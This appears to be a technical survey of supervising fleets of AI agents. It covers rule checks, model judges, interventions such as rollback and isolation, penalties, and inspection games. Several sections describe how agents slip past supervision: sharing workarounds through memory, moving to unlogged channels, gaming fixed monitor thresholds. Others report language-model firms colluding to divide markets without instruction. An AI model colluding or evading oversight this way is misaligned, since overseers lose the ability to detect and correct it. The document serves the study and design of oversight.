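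The rules AI models write tend to fail by being too narrow or too broad. In the AgentSpec study, some rules written by OpenAI's o1 model protected only the files named in the examples, while a robot rule banned all pouring and so prevented the robot from watering a plant. The o1 rules stopped 87% of risky programs but prevented lawbreaking in only five of the eight traffic scenarios. The robot results are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues report 95.56% both as the share of risky cases stopped and as precision, the share of flagged cases that were really risky. They then report recall, which normally means the share of risky cases stopped, as 70.96%.

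*NOMOS* (2026), which converts written policies into automatic checks, calls these the closest earlier measurements to its own. It found no comparable system whose developers had counted how often each type of defect occurs in the rules a model extracts from a policy. Until more developers count these defects, someone should read a model's rules before they take effect.

### Which proposals report experiments

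| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Kaptein and colleagues | None, by their own account |
| Raghav and colleagues | A method for future evaluation |
| Jin and colleagues | Published code, without formal guarantees of safety |
| Tallam | Tests of the decision engine with simulated agents |
| Wang and colleagues | Tests of three kinds of agent |
| Zheng and colleagues | A study of 64 projects and tests of working agents |

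Tallam's tests included 5,000 random chains of delegation, and the engine calculated the correct permissions for every one. Each decision took about 5 to 15 microseconds. This excludes looking up how sensitive the data is, which could take much longer.

The experimental results are also mixed on whether such checks help agents complete tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that fixed checks just before an action can raise the share of tasks that agents complete. The checks blocked mistakes that would have damaged the agents' records without anyone noticing and made the tasks impossible to finish. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested checks on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and found no significant effect. A check can help only if the agent would otherwise make a mistake that the rules cover, so results probably depend heavily on the agent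 and the benchmark. None of these results comes from a large fleet, where rules that use shared state would matter most.

### Fixed rules and model judges

Another AI model can judge each action in place of a fixed rule. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a judge that reads the written policy and the whole interaction before the agent answers each user message. The judge also intervenes when software intercepts an unauthorised attempt to change data.

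Kaptein and colleagues prefer fixed rules mainly because they are easier to audit. If the log contains a rule's inputs and the version in force at the time, an auditor can run the rule again and get the same answer. A model might give a different answer the second time, or its provider might have withdrawn it by then. The auditor could read the model's explanation but could not confirm that it was the real reason for the decision.

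A reproducible decision can still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which tested fixed rules alongside a model as judge, warns that its rules are not proof that a policy is complete. If somebody leaves a file off a rule's list of protected files, the rule will fail to protect that file every time. One of the rules that o1 wrote forbade heating unsuitable objects on a stove, but its code did not treat a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. A model judge might well have recognised the danger without a specific entry for wine.

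Fixed rules cover more cases when they refer to effects instead of named actions, though somebody still has to anticipate the effect. Tallam gives the example of a support agent that needs approval for large refunds. A rule about refunds would miss a series of small credits with the same total value, but a rule about any action that gives money to a customer would cover both.

Model judges can be wrong about what a user has agreed to, as Anthropic's monitor for coding agents can. The judge in *PolicyGuide* runs on the same model as the agent it checks, so both may miss the same problems. *ToolGuardian* also notes that every model decision costs money, while a fixed rule costs almost nothing to run once written.

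Fixed rules and judges can work together. Kaptein and colleagues suggest treating a judge's verdict as another step in the agent's path. A fixed rule can then require a favourable verdict before certain actions, such as emailing a file to an outsider. An auditor could not reproduce the verdict, but could confirm that the judge gave one and that the engine followed it.

A fixed rule should block actions that an organisation can name in advance and would never accept, such as carrying deal information across the barrier, even if the judge approves them. The judge is more useful for the remaining cases, which might otherwise go unchecked. If the judge keeps refusing the same kind of action for good reasons, a person can write a rule against that kind of action, run the rule without enforcement for a while to count the false alarms, and then enforce it.

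## Acting: stopping, limiting and penalising agents

A supervisor often learns of a problem only after an agent has acted and other agents have used the result. The acting layer then has to intervene while the rest of the fleet is still working. It can intervene directly, by restricting what agents can do, or indirectly, by penalising violations so that agents have less reason to commit them.

### From approval to shutdown

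The table lists six direct interventions, from mild to severe.

| Intervention | What the supervisor needs | Effect on agents that depend on this one | Can the supervisor undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | A person or model that answers in time | They wait | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Redirect | A safe alternative, or a refusal that explains the problem | They may get a different result from the one they expected | Yes, until the alternative takes effect |
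| Limit the rate | A count of actions and a queue | Their inputs arrive late | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Isolate | Control of every channel the agent uses | They get nothing new, but may already hold its bad output | Yes, if the supervisor keeps the agent's state and messages |
| Roll back | Saved earlier states and a record of who used what | They may have to redo their own work | Only if it also saved the later state |
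| Stop | Control of the agent's process, its credentials and any agents it started | They lose a supplier, perhaps halfway through a task | The agent can restart, but unsaved work is gone |

Redirection has a long history in robotics, where a simple, well-tested controller can take over from a more capable but less predictable one. Rate limits mainly give reviewers more time to respond. An agent in the earlier imaginary fleet would take 180 actions during a half-hour review, and a limit of one action a minute would cut that to 30. A rate limit doesn't help if a single action, such as deleting a database, can do the damage.

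Rolling back restores files and memory but cannot unsend an email. The problem is worse for robots. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) note in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that a collision or a dropped object has no equivalent in ordinary software, where a blocked message leaves no physical trace. They tested a supervisor that can interrupt a simulated robot, restore a safe state or hand control to a person. When conditions changed during a task, the supervisor reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22%.

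The severity of an intervention should depend partly on how likely the alarm is to be right. If a supervisor stopped an agent for each of the 285 daily cases from the earlier example of tiered monitors, about 200 of the stops would be mistakes. Pausing those agents briefly instead would delay each by only a few minutes. *AgentForesight* (2026), which presents a system for predicting failures early, therefore recommends graded responses and warns against using its alarms as a hard kill switch.

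### When the bad output has already spread

The timing of an intervention can matter more than its severity. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a household service in which a planning agent supplies a schedule with one corrupted entry. An assistant reads the schedule, answers questions and sometimes switches a lamp. A separate automation agent controls other devices and never reads the schedule. The table shows average results when the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

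| Response | Wrong lamp commands after the alarm | Answers based on the bad schedule | Commands from the unaffected automation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the bad schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Pause everything the schedule has reached | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Withdraw only the assistant's lamp permission | 0 | about 33 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule achieved nothing because the assistant already had it in memory. When the alarm came before the assistant first read the schedule, blocking it prevented every wrong command and kept all 45 answers correct.

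Zhan and colleagues propose the last two responses. Their system, Airlock, records which agents read which data. After an alarm, it uses those records to trace everything that used the bad output, directly or indirectly. It can then pause all the affected work, or look for the least disruptive set of restrictions that keeps the bad data from reaching any protected action. It considers only restrictions that should arrive in time, since a command to the busiest site sometimes took more than two seconds. Airlock can release a paused task, but it does not restore permissions it has withdrawn.

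The narrower response is not always better. The assistant kept answering questions but got every one wrong, which counted as acceptable only because the researchers had classified answers as unprotected. In a later test with language models and real lamps, the error affected only one room's booking. With the narrower response, five of six questions were answered correctly, while pausing everything left all six unanswered.

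Zhan and colleagues also compared Airlock with the controls in two existing toolkits for building multi-agent systems, Google's A2A and LangGraph.

| Response | Runs with no harmful action after the alarm | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a saved state | 18 of 18 | 16% |
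| Airlock, pause everything affected | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, fewest necessary restrictions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Returning to a saved state eventually allowed the healthy work to finish, but it also repeated 25 actions in the outside world. Repeating an action may be harmless for a lamp, but not for a payment.

Most of these tests used scripted workers in place of language models. Airlock also depends on controlling every channel, receiving a correct alarm about the source, and agents not adapting to evade it. Its central log is a weakness in large systems. In a stress test with 63 agents spread over as many as 63 sites, the log fell up to 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs had no harmful action after the alarm. The system never reported the fault as contained in those runs. Some companies already run fleets much larger than 63 agents.

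### Measures for the whole fleet

Sometimes the supervisor can't identify a source, or too many agents are affected to treat one by one. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors spread between language-model agents, gives a condition for an error to grow in its early stages:

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β measures how readily agents pass the error on, δ measures how readily they correct it, and ρ(A) measures how densely the network connects them. If every agent has the same number of contacts, ρ(A) equals that number. With β at 0.05 and δ at 0.3, an error would grow among agents with eight contacts each (0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which is more than 0.3) and die out among agents with five (0.05 × 5 = 0.25, which is less).

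A supervisor could slow the spread of errors between agents by cutting connections, limiting messages or adding checks. One study tested only interventions on messages and left the network unchanged. It found that detecting an error did not reliably contain it unless the system also rolled back or isolated the affected work. Late corrections worked less well because agents had accumulated more false information in their context.

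A *circuit breaker* pauses a whole activity when some measurement crosses a limit. For example, a supervisor might suspend all new delegations for five minutes if a fifth of the fleet's tool calls fail within a minute. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund work on circuit breakers, deliberate desynchronisation and limits on action rates. But it cites no evidence that they stabilise fleets of AI agents, and the best evidence comes from other fields.

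US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020. China tried a similar rule in January 2016, with limits of 5% and 7%. Trading closed early on two of the first four days, once within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Many observers thought it had made the falls worse, because traders who expected a halt rushed to sell before it. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody can observe what prices would have done without the halts. But AI agents that can predict a pause might also rush to act before it, for example by sending their remaining emails.

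Circuit breakers in computing usually work on a smaller scale. If a service keeps failing, the programs that use it stop sending requests, wait, and then send one to see whether the service has recovered. A fleet supervisor could likewise restart a few agents before the rest.

*Desynchronisation* prevents agents from all acting at the same moment. Suppose 1,000 agents lose access to a database and all try again exactly ten seconds later. The database receives 1,000 requests at once and may fail again. If each agent adds a random delay of up to a minute, the database receives about 17 requests a second. Early Ethernet networks used random delays to keep computers from repeatedly transmitting over each other. The agents in Riedl's guessing game had a similar problem when they all reacted in the same way. Random delays are easy to add and need no central control, but they don't help if the agents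 are all making the same mistake.

### Interrupting agents that learn together

Interruptions can also change what agents learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road, Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Both cars learn by trial and error to arrive quickly and keep a safe distance. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam can still brake, but he is now afraid to, even when there is snow on the road.

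El Mhamdi and colleagues define two conditions that would prevent this. Agents must keep trying every action in every situation despite the interruptions, and what an agent learns from taking an action in a given situation must not depend on how likely interruptions are.

They prove that agents can meet both conditions if each one sees what all the others did and its learning rule doesn't use the interruption probability. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, has such a rule. The result fails if agents see only their own actions. In the proof's example, agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and score a point if they match. B might prefer 1 and pick 0 only 10% of the time. If an operator then forces B to choose 1 in half of all rounds, B picks 0 only 5% of the time, so choosing 0 looks worse to A even though the game hasn't changed.

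The remedy is to tell every agent after each step whether the operator interrupted anyone, and have all of them ignore the interrupted steps when learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this works, but a large fleet loses many steps this way. If an operator independently interrupts each of 1,000 agents in 0.1% of steps, about 37% of steps remain usable. At 1%, only about one step in 23,000 is usable. A developer could discard only the steps in which a closely connected agent was interrupted, but the proof does not cover that.

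The decision to interrupt also must not depend on the step's outcome. If an operator discarded every trip that ended in a crash, the cars would learn that crashes never happen. A supervisor that intervenes after seeing a bad result could create the same bias.

The proofs apply to agents that keep a table of values for a finite number of situations and actions. The paper leaves neural networks to future work. Language models don't usually learn this way while in use, but a developer who trains them on logs of supervised work could encounter the same problem.

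### Making an act impossible or making it costly

Researchers in normative multi-agent systems, the study of rules for groups of software agents, distinguish *regimentation* from *enforcement*. Regimentation makes a forbidden act impossible, like a station gate that opens only with a ticket. Enforcement leaves the act possible but attaches a consequence to it, like an inspector who fines passengers without tickets. The blocking rules in the policy layer are a form of regimentation.

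Regimentation is the obvious choice where it works, because it does not depend on the agent's goals. *Governing Governance* (2017) notes that it sometimes fails because the barrier may be impossible to build, or because a barrier allows no exceptions, such as for a driver who must speed in an emergency. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) adds that regimentation reduces the agents' autonomy, and describes a supervisor that revises its rules while the system runs if they are not serving its goals.

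Some harms come from a pattern of actions rather than any single act. If two firms each gradually stop making the product the other sells, each production decision may be legal. A supervisor can penalise the pattern even though it has no particular action to block.

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) divides enforcement into identifying a violation, choosing a suitable sanction and applying it. For AI agents, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests lowering an agent's score, which can lead to it being given less valuable work, and restricting its capabilities or its contact with other agents. These sanctions can become more severe after repeated violations or when the evidence is stronger.

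### When a penalty deters

Suppose a violation brings an agent a gain G, and the supervisor detects it with probability p and imposes a sanction S. If the agent keeps the gain either way, its expected benefit is:

G − pS

An agent loses on average from a violation when pS > G, or p > G/S, where p is the probability of detection, S is the sanction and G is the agent's gain from the violation. With a gain of 10 and a sanction of 50, the supervisor has to detect more than 20% of violations. At 15% detection, the agent gains 2.5 on average, and at 25% it loses 2.5.

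False alarms raise the requirement. If the supervisor also penalises honest agents with probability q, honesty has an expected cost of qS, and the condition becomes:

(p − q) × S > G

If the false-alarm rate in the same example is 5%, the detection rate has to exceed 25%. A larger sanction would lower this threshold, but it would also increase the harm to agents that did nothing wrong.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If an agent gains 10 per round for five rounds before a sanction arrives, it gains 50, so a sanction of 50 would only cancel the benefit, even if detection were certain.

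### The Institutional AI experiment

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested enforcement on language models that run competing firms in a Cournot market, where each firm chooses how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms can each make the same two products. In every round, the models see past prices, quantities, profits and market shares. They can save notes for later rounds but cannot message each other. They are instructed to maximise long-run profit and are given no instruction to collude. In an earlier study of the same kind of market, language models had nonetheless divided the products between them, so that each firm faced little competition.

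The experiment compared three conditions. In one, the firms had no rules. In another, their prompts contained a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market, with a warning that someone might monitor them. In the last, an automated institution watched the market and imposed penalties. It had three main parts:

- The *governance graph* is a public list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm can go from active to warned, fined and suspended, and there are also routes back to good standing.
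- The *Oracle* is ordinary software that looks for signs of collusion in public market data. It checks whether the firms change output together, keep their outputs unusually similar, specialise in different products, or dominate individual markets.
- The *Controller* applies the consequences. It confirms that the graph permits a move, issues the warning, fine or suspension, and records it in a log that nobody can edit.

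Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind this design in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title. They argue that training and prompts may not control an agent once its goals differ from its developer's, so the agent's surroundings should make compliance the most rewarding choice.

Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. If collusion raised a firm's profit from $1,000 to $1,200, a fine at the lowest rate would be $420, which would deter collusion only if the chance of being fined exceeded 48%. At the highest rate, the chance would need to exceed only 17%. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period. A firm that behaves better for two rounds earns a credit that can reduce a fine.

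The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three configurations gave both firms the same model, and three paired different models. They ran each configuration 15 times in each condition, for 90 runs per condition. They scored each run from tier 0 (no sign of collusion) to tier 4 (severe), based on how far firm specialisation and market concentration exceeded their levels under normal competition.

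| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion (tiers 3 and 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The penalties reduced the mean tier in all six configurations. The paper reports extremely small p-values for the 90 runs, but runs with the same models are not fully independent. A stricter test that treats each configuration as one observation gives p = 0.031, the lowest possible value with six configurations. The written ban had no consistent effect. It lowered the mean tier for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

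The institution took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In runs with any penalty, the first took effect in about the fifth round. The institution therefore worked partly by deterrence and partly by repeated correction, since a perfect deterrent would never need to impose a penalty.

### What the penalties did, and where they might fail

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. Firms under the institution also received a notice every round with their current status and advice to make a wider mix of products. Firms under the written ban received no such notices. A condition with notices but no fines would have shown how much of the improvement came from the notices.

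The measure of success also overlaps with the Oracle's signals, because the researchers scored collusion by the same specialisation and concentration that the institution penalised. Firms could have learned to diversify just enough to avoid penalties while keeping prices high in some other way. Lower profits suggest that competition did increase, but fines may account for part of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and propose tests with more firms and with direct communication.

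The Oracle had few suspects because there were only two firms. In a large fleet, finding the responsible agent is much harder, and mistakes weaken deterrence. If a supervisor detects 40% of violations but blames the right agent only half the time, a violator faces a 20% chance of a sanction. In the example with a gain of 10 and a sanction of 50, that is no longer enough to deter the violation, even before counting the penalties on innocent agents.

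More firms might make collusion harder to sustain. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites research in which additional sellers reduced collusion between language models, though not steadily. The evidence on mixing models is less clear. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites a finding that language models collude less when they differ, but in the Cournot experiment without rules, pairs of different models had a mean tier of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for identical ones.

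The Oracle also had complete and accurate evidence, because every quantity and price was public and no firm could hide or falsify its output. But agents in a company's fleet may coordinate through channels that nobody logs, which lowers the chance of detection and might make any practical sanction too weak to deter them.

The institution was in place from the start, so the experiment shows that penalties can limit collusion as it develops. *Sticky Collusion* notes that earlier interventions of this kind all act at that stage. Breaking up established collusion may be harder.

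Penalties may work even if agents don't know about them in advance. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) ran a market in which two firms used DeepSeek-V3.1 to set prices. Garra's collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Without regulation, a prompt that encouraged firms to protect their profits produced an index of 0.57. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced it to 0.24. A penalty that grew with overpricing reduced it to 0.08, though the agents saw only their lower profits, not the penalty rule.

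Each condition had only seven runs, so these differences are rough. The penalty also came out of profits in every round of overpricing, which gave the agents frequent feedback. An agent facing a large but rare sanction has much less to learn from and would probably need to be told about it.

Garra also tried adding a third seller that set random prices around the original competitive level. This pushed prices below the new competitive level in every run, without any detection or penalty. But a regulator can't easily add a real seller to a market, and very low prices may not be desirable.

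In both experiments, the agents were told to maximise profit, so a fine counted against the goal in their prompt. An agent that writes software or answers customers may have nothing comparable to lose. A lower score matters only if it affects the agent's later choices, through its memory, its prompt or further training. A sanction on one task will not deter an agent that starts the next without memory, unless the agent is told about it. If the owner can replace the agent with a new copy under a new name, the copy may start with a clean record. In those cases, the supervisor has to rely on direct restrictions or penalise the owner instead.

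## When the supervised agents learn: the failure of the fixed-opponent assumption

Penalties deter only agents that change their behaviour in response. But an agent that can learn from a fine can also learn from a blocked command or an audit, and some of what it learns may make supervision less effective. Several of the designs described so far ignore this. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated network of supervisors, for example, dishonest teams lied at the same rate throughout, even though supervisors were checking them.

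### What the assumption says

Designers usually choose the rule, threshold or trained monitor that would have worked best on records of the fleet's past behaviour, and expect the fleet to go on behaving the same way. If L(g, b) is the loss when the supervisor uses policy g and the fleet behaves as b, the designers choose the g that minimises L(g, b₀), where b₀ is the recorded behaviour. But once g is in place, the fleet adapts to it and behaves as b(g), so the actual loss is L(g, b(g)).

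The fixed-opponent assumption is that supervising agents doesn't change their behaviour, or b(g) = b₀. "Opponent" is a game theory term and doesn't imply that the agents are hostile.

The fixed-opponent assumption can be reasonable when supervision doesn't affect behaviour, as with a software bug that causes the same crashes whether or not anyone is watching for them. But when agents change their behaviour in response to supervision, a supervisor can do well on every past record and fail soon after launch. Collecting more records from before the launch would not help, because none of them shows how agents react to the new supervisor.

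If the supervisor learns too, each side keeps changing the problem the other faces. Researchers call such a problem non-stationary. In Li and Zhu's example of malware detection, defenders train a detector, attackers alter their malware until it gets through, and the defenders retrain. Li and Zhu regard this cycle as a structural property of defences that learn, so better engineering would not end it. They also point out that conventional security procedures assume threats change more slowly than people can update the rules.

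### Training, memory and copying

Agents can learn in several ways, which differ in speed and in how many agents they affect.

| How agents learn | What changes | When behaviour changes | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights | When the developer releases a new version | All agents that run on the new version |
| Memory | Notes kept between tasks | On the next task | The agent that keeps the notes |
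| Copying | What agents read from each other | When another agent reads it | Potentially the whole fleet |

Training can teach agents to avoid supervision even if nobody intends it. Suppose a developer trains a model on logs of successfully completed tasks. Runs in which the supervisor blocked a necessary step are less likely to be in those logs, so the model learns more from runs that happened to avoid the block.

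Freezing a model's weights prevents learning through weight updates, but an agent with memory can still record that one command was refused and another worked. Other agents can then copy the discovery. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of finding a way around a rule. After ten days, about ten agents will have found it if they share nothing. If they all read the same notes, all 1,000 will almost certainly be able to use it, because only one agent has to find it.

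### Displacement without intent

Agents can get around a rule without hostile intent, or even learning. Suppose an agent sends 70% of its files by email, 20% through a shared folder and 10% by public link. If the supervisor blocks email attachments and the agent keeps using the other two routes in the same ratio, the folder's share rises to 67% and the public link's to 33%. The agent is still only trying to deliver files, but it now uses public links more than three times as often.

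If the supervisor monitors public links less closely than email, the block may have made leaks harder to detect. The rule would still seem to have worked perfectly to anyone who checked only the email log. A supervisor therefore has to compare all routes before and after a block. Some systems rely on displacement. When Anthropic's check on coding agents refuses an action, for example, the agent is expected to look for another way to do its task. This is useful when the alternative is safer.

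### An inspection game

Game theorists study this kind of conflict with inspection games, in which one player may break a rule and the other may check. In the earlier deterrence example, an agent gains 10 from each violation and loses 50 if the supervisor catches it. An audit lowers the supervisor's payoff by 1, but it always detects a violation and prevents a loss of 20.

The agent has violated the rule in 2% of its recorded actions. Auditing a random action therefore prevents an average loss of 0.4 (2% of the 20 lost per violation) but itself incurs a loss of 1, so the supervisor stops auditing. This is the right decision if the violation rate stays at 2% without audits. But if the agent learns that nobody is auditing, it will violate the rule every time, and the supervisor will lose 20 per action, 50 times what it expected.

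If the supervisor responds by auditing everything, the agent stops violating. The audits then look like a waste of money, so the supervisor stops them and the cycle starts again. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that such games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts at random with a set probability and neither can gain by changing its own. Here, the supervisor audits 20% of actions, so the expected penalty of 10 equals the agent's gain. The agent violates 5% of the time, so the expected saving from an audit equals its cost of 1. The supervisor's total cost is 1 per action.

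The supervisor can do much better by committing in advance to audit slightly more than 20% of actions. At 21%, a violation lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 on average, so an agent that knows the rate has no reason to commit one. The supervisor's only loss then comes from the audits themselves.

| Situation | Audits | Violations | Supervisor's cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits, agent does not adapt | 0% | 2% | 0.40 |
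| No audits, agent learns | 0% | 100% | 20.00 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 20% | 5% | 1.00 |
| Commitment to audit 21% | 21% | 0% | 0.21 |

Wrongly assuming that the agent is fixed leads to a far larger loss here than wrongly assuming that it learns. If the supervisor audits 21% of actions and the agent still violates 2% of the time, the total loss is about 0.53, only 0.13 more than with no audits. If the supervisor stops auditing and the agent learns, the loss from the mistake is nearly 20.

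### Why larger penalties may not reduce violations

In the mixed equilibrium, the agent's violation rate depends on the supervisor's costs, and the supervisor's audit rate depends on the agent's costs. Doubling the penalty to 100 would therefore halve the audit rate to 10% and leave the violation rate at 5%.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same result for a model that solves problems, called the solver, and another that audits its answers. Their formulas are:

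share of good behaviour = (value of a catch − cost of an audit) / (value of a catch + cost of a false alarm)

audit rate = gain from misbehaving / (reward for good behaviour − reward when caught)

The size of the penalty appears only in the formula for the audit rate. With the numbers above, the formulas give a violation rate of 5% and an audit rate of 20%. If each audit of a harmless action lowered the supervisor's payoff by an extra 1, for example by delaying useful work, the supervisor would have less reason to audit and violations would rise to 9.5%.

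Agarwal and colleagues also find that the equilibrium is not generally a stable attractor, so two models that adjust gradually to each other may never settle there.

Larger penalties do help a supervisor that can commit. With a penalty of 100, it could deter violations by auditing just over 10% of actions, at a cost of about 0.1. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a related problem, in which an organisation audits people who may lie to get benefits or credit. They prove that higher penalties or cheaper audits can only help an organisation that commits to its audit rates beforehand.

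### What commitment requires

Commitment helps because the supervisor no longer has to justify each audit by what it expects to find. Without commitment, it audits only if there are enough violations to make auditing worthwhile, so some violations must remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that the power to commit, which it calls "inspector leadership", improves the inspector's result. *Audit Games* (2013) considers a hospital that checks whether employees have opened patients' records improperly. It finds that the hospital does better with commitment than in any equilibrium without it, and that commitment makes the employee's choice simpler and so more predictable.

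The supervisor has to keep auditing even when the audits find nothing. In the example, a successful programme would catch no violations, and a manager looking for savings might cut it for that reason. The organisation could make such a cut harder by putting the audit rate in the policy layer and requiring separate approval to change it.

The agent must also learn the rate. At a 21% audit rate, an agent learning only from experience would need about 6,600 violations to be reasonably sure that violating loses money, because the average loss is only 0.5 and individual results vary widely. At 30%, the average loss is 5, and about 84 violations would be enough. The higher rate costs an extra 0.09 per action, which could be well worth it to deter the agent sooner. The supervisor could instead announce the rate, but the agent would have to take the announcement seriously. In the Cournot experiment,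 a written ban with a warning about possible monitoring had no consistent effect.

Finally, the supervisor must know the payoffs. If the agent really gains 15 from a violation, the supervisor has to audit more than 30% of actions. At 21%, the agent would violate every time, and the supervisor would lose about 16 per action. A slightly low estimate of the agent's gain can therefore make the programme fail. Estimating the gain is harder in a fleet because agents with different tasks may gain different amounts.

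Das and colleagues assume that the organisation knows the payoffs, but not always the mix of people it will face. When it doesn't know the mix, their algorithm learns from repeated rounds, and its average shortfall against the best fixed audit policy shrinks towards zero. They also assume that people with several equally good choices pick the one that is worst for the organisation. The audit rate in the example therefore has to be above 20%, because at exactly 20% the agent gains nothing by complying and might violate every time. Any rate above 20% works, but there is always a slightly lower one that also works and requires less auditing, so no exact optimum exists.

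They also find that audit rates that respond to the overall pattern of reports do no better than rates fixed in advance. This result assumes, among other things, that no single person can noticeably change that pattern. A fixed rule can therefore work well against people who adapt, if its designers took that adaptation into account.

### Measuring regret when the opponent reacts

A supervisor that learns needs a way to judge its past choices. Computer scientists often use regret, the difference between the loss a learner suffered and the loss it would have had by always taking the best single action. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows that the usual definition is inadequate when the opponent reacts to the learner's actions.

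Let fₜ be the loss in round t, which may depend on all the learner's actions up to then. The learner's actual actions are X₁, X₂ and so on, and y is the alternative action. On average:

ordinary regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret measures how much better the learner would have done with a different action in each round if the opponent had still responded to the original actions. That situation is impossible when the opponent reacts to what the learner does. Policy regret measures how much better the learner would have done by taking the alternative action from the start, with the opponent responding to that action. The two are equal if the opponent doesn't react.

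In the inspection game, ordinary regret and policy regret can be far apart. In the mixed equilibrium, the agent violates 5% of the time and the supervisor's cost is 1 per action. If those violations stay fixed, every audit rate gives the same cost, because each audit saves on average exactly what it costs. Ordinary regret is therefore zero. But committing to audit 21% of actions would have cost only 0.21 per action, so policy regret is 0.79 per action, or 790,000 over a million actions.

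A learner can keep its ordinary regret low by provoking its opponent into making every option equally bad. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this by repeatedly choosing the same action. Its regret hardly grows because the alternatives look just as poor. A fleet supervisor might do something similar if its checks pushed agents into an unlogged channel. Every audit policy would then look equally useless, although a different policy from the start might have kept the agents where the supervisor could see them.

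Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. In their proof, the opponent bases all later losses on the learner's first action. A wrong first action brings the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the learner does. A learner with a 50% chance of starting badly would on average incur the maximum loss in half of all later rounds, yet its ordinary regret would be zero.

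The result is better if the opponent remembers only a limited number of recent rounds. The learner can then repeat each action for a batch of rounds longer than the opponent's memory and judge the action by its average loss. For a standard set of learning problems, this raises the growth of regret over T rounds from about T^(1/2) to T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds is then about 10,000 instead of 1,000, but the larger figure includes the effect of the opponent's reactions.

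For a fleet, this suggests keeping an audit rate or threshold in place long enough for agents to respond before judging its effect. If agents take a week to adjust, a supervisor that changes its policy daily will measure reactions to older policies. But agents that keep permanent notes may not forget earlier policies within any practical period, and training can also have lasting effects.

Researchers have since extended the idea. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines how the two kinds of regret relate when both players learn. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) applies policy regret to games whose state changes as players act. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) covers games where players cannot see the whole state, but it still considers opponents with limited memory.

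A result about "policy regret" doesn't necessarily account for how other agents would react. Barakat, Lazarsfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances*, study agents that learn while controlling a shared system. They prove bounds on "individual policy regret", but their comparison keeps the other agents' actual actions fixed. The result shows that an agent can learn well in a changing environment, but not how the other agents would have responded to a different policy.

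### Scripted attackers

Experiments in automated computer defence show how easily a test can assume a fixed opponent. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained defenders in a simulated factory network called CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition that scored defenders against three scripted agents. One took the shortest route to the most important server, one explored the network methodically, and one did nothing.

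The most successful type of defender was hierarchical. A selector identified the attacker, then handed control to a defender trained against it. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a defender of this type, built for the two active attackers. One version of its selector identified the exploring attacker by checking whether the attacker scanned two different computers in its first four steps. The selector made this decision only once per attack.

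This is a good solution to the problem the researchers set, because the scripts behave differently at the start. But an attacker that learned the rule could scan a second computer early and then head straight for the server. That one extra scan would leave it facing the wrong defender for the rest of the attack.

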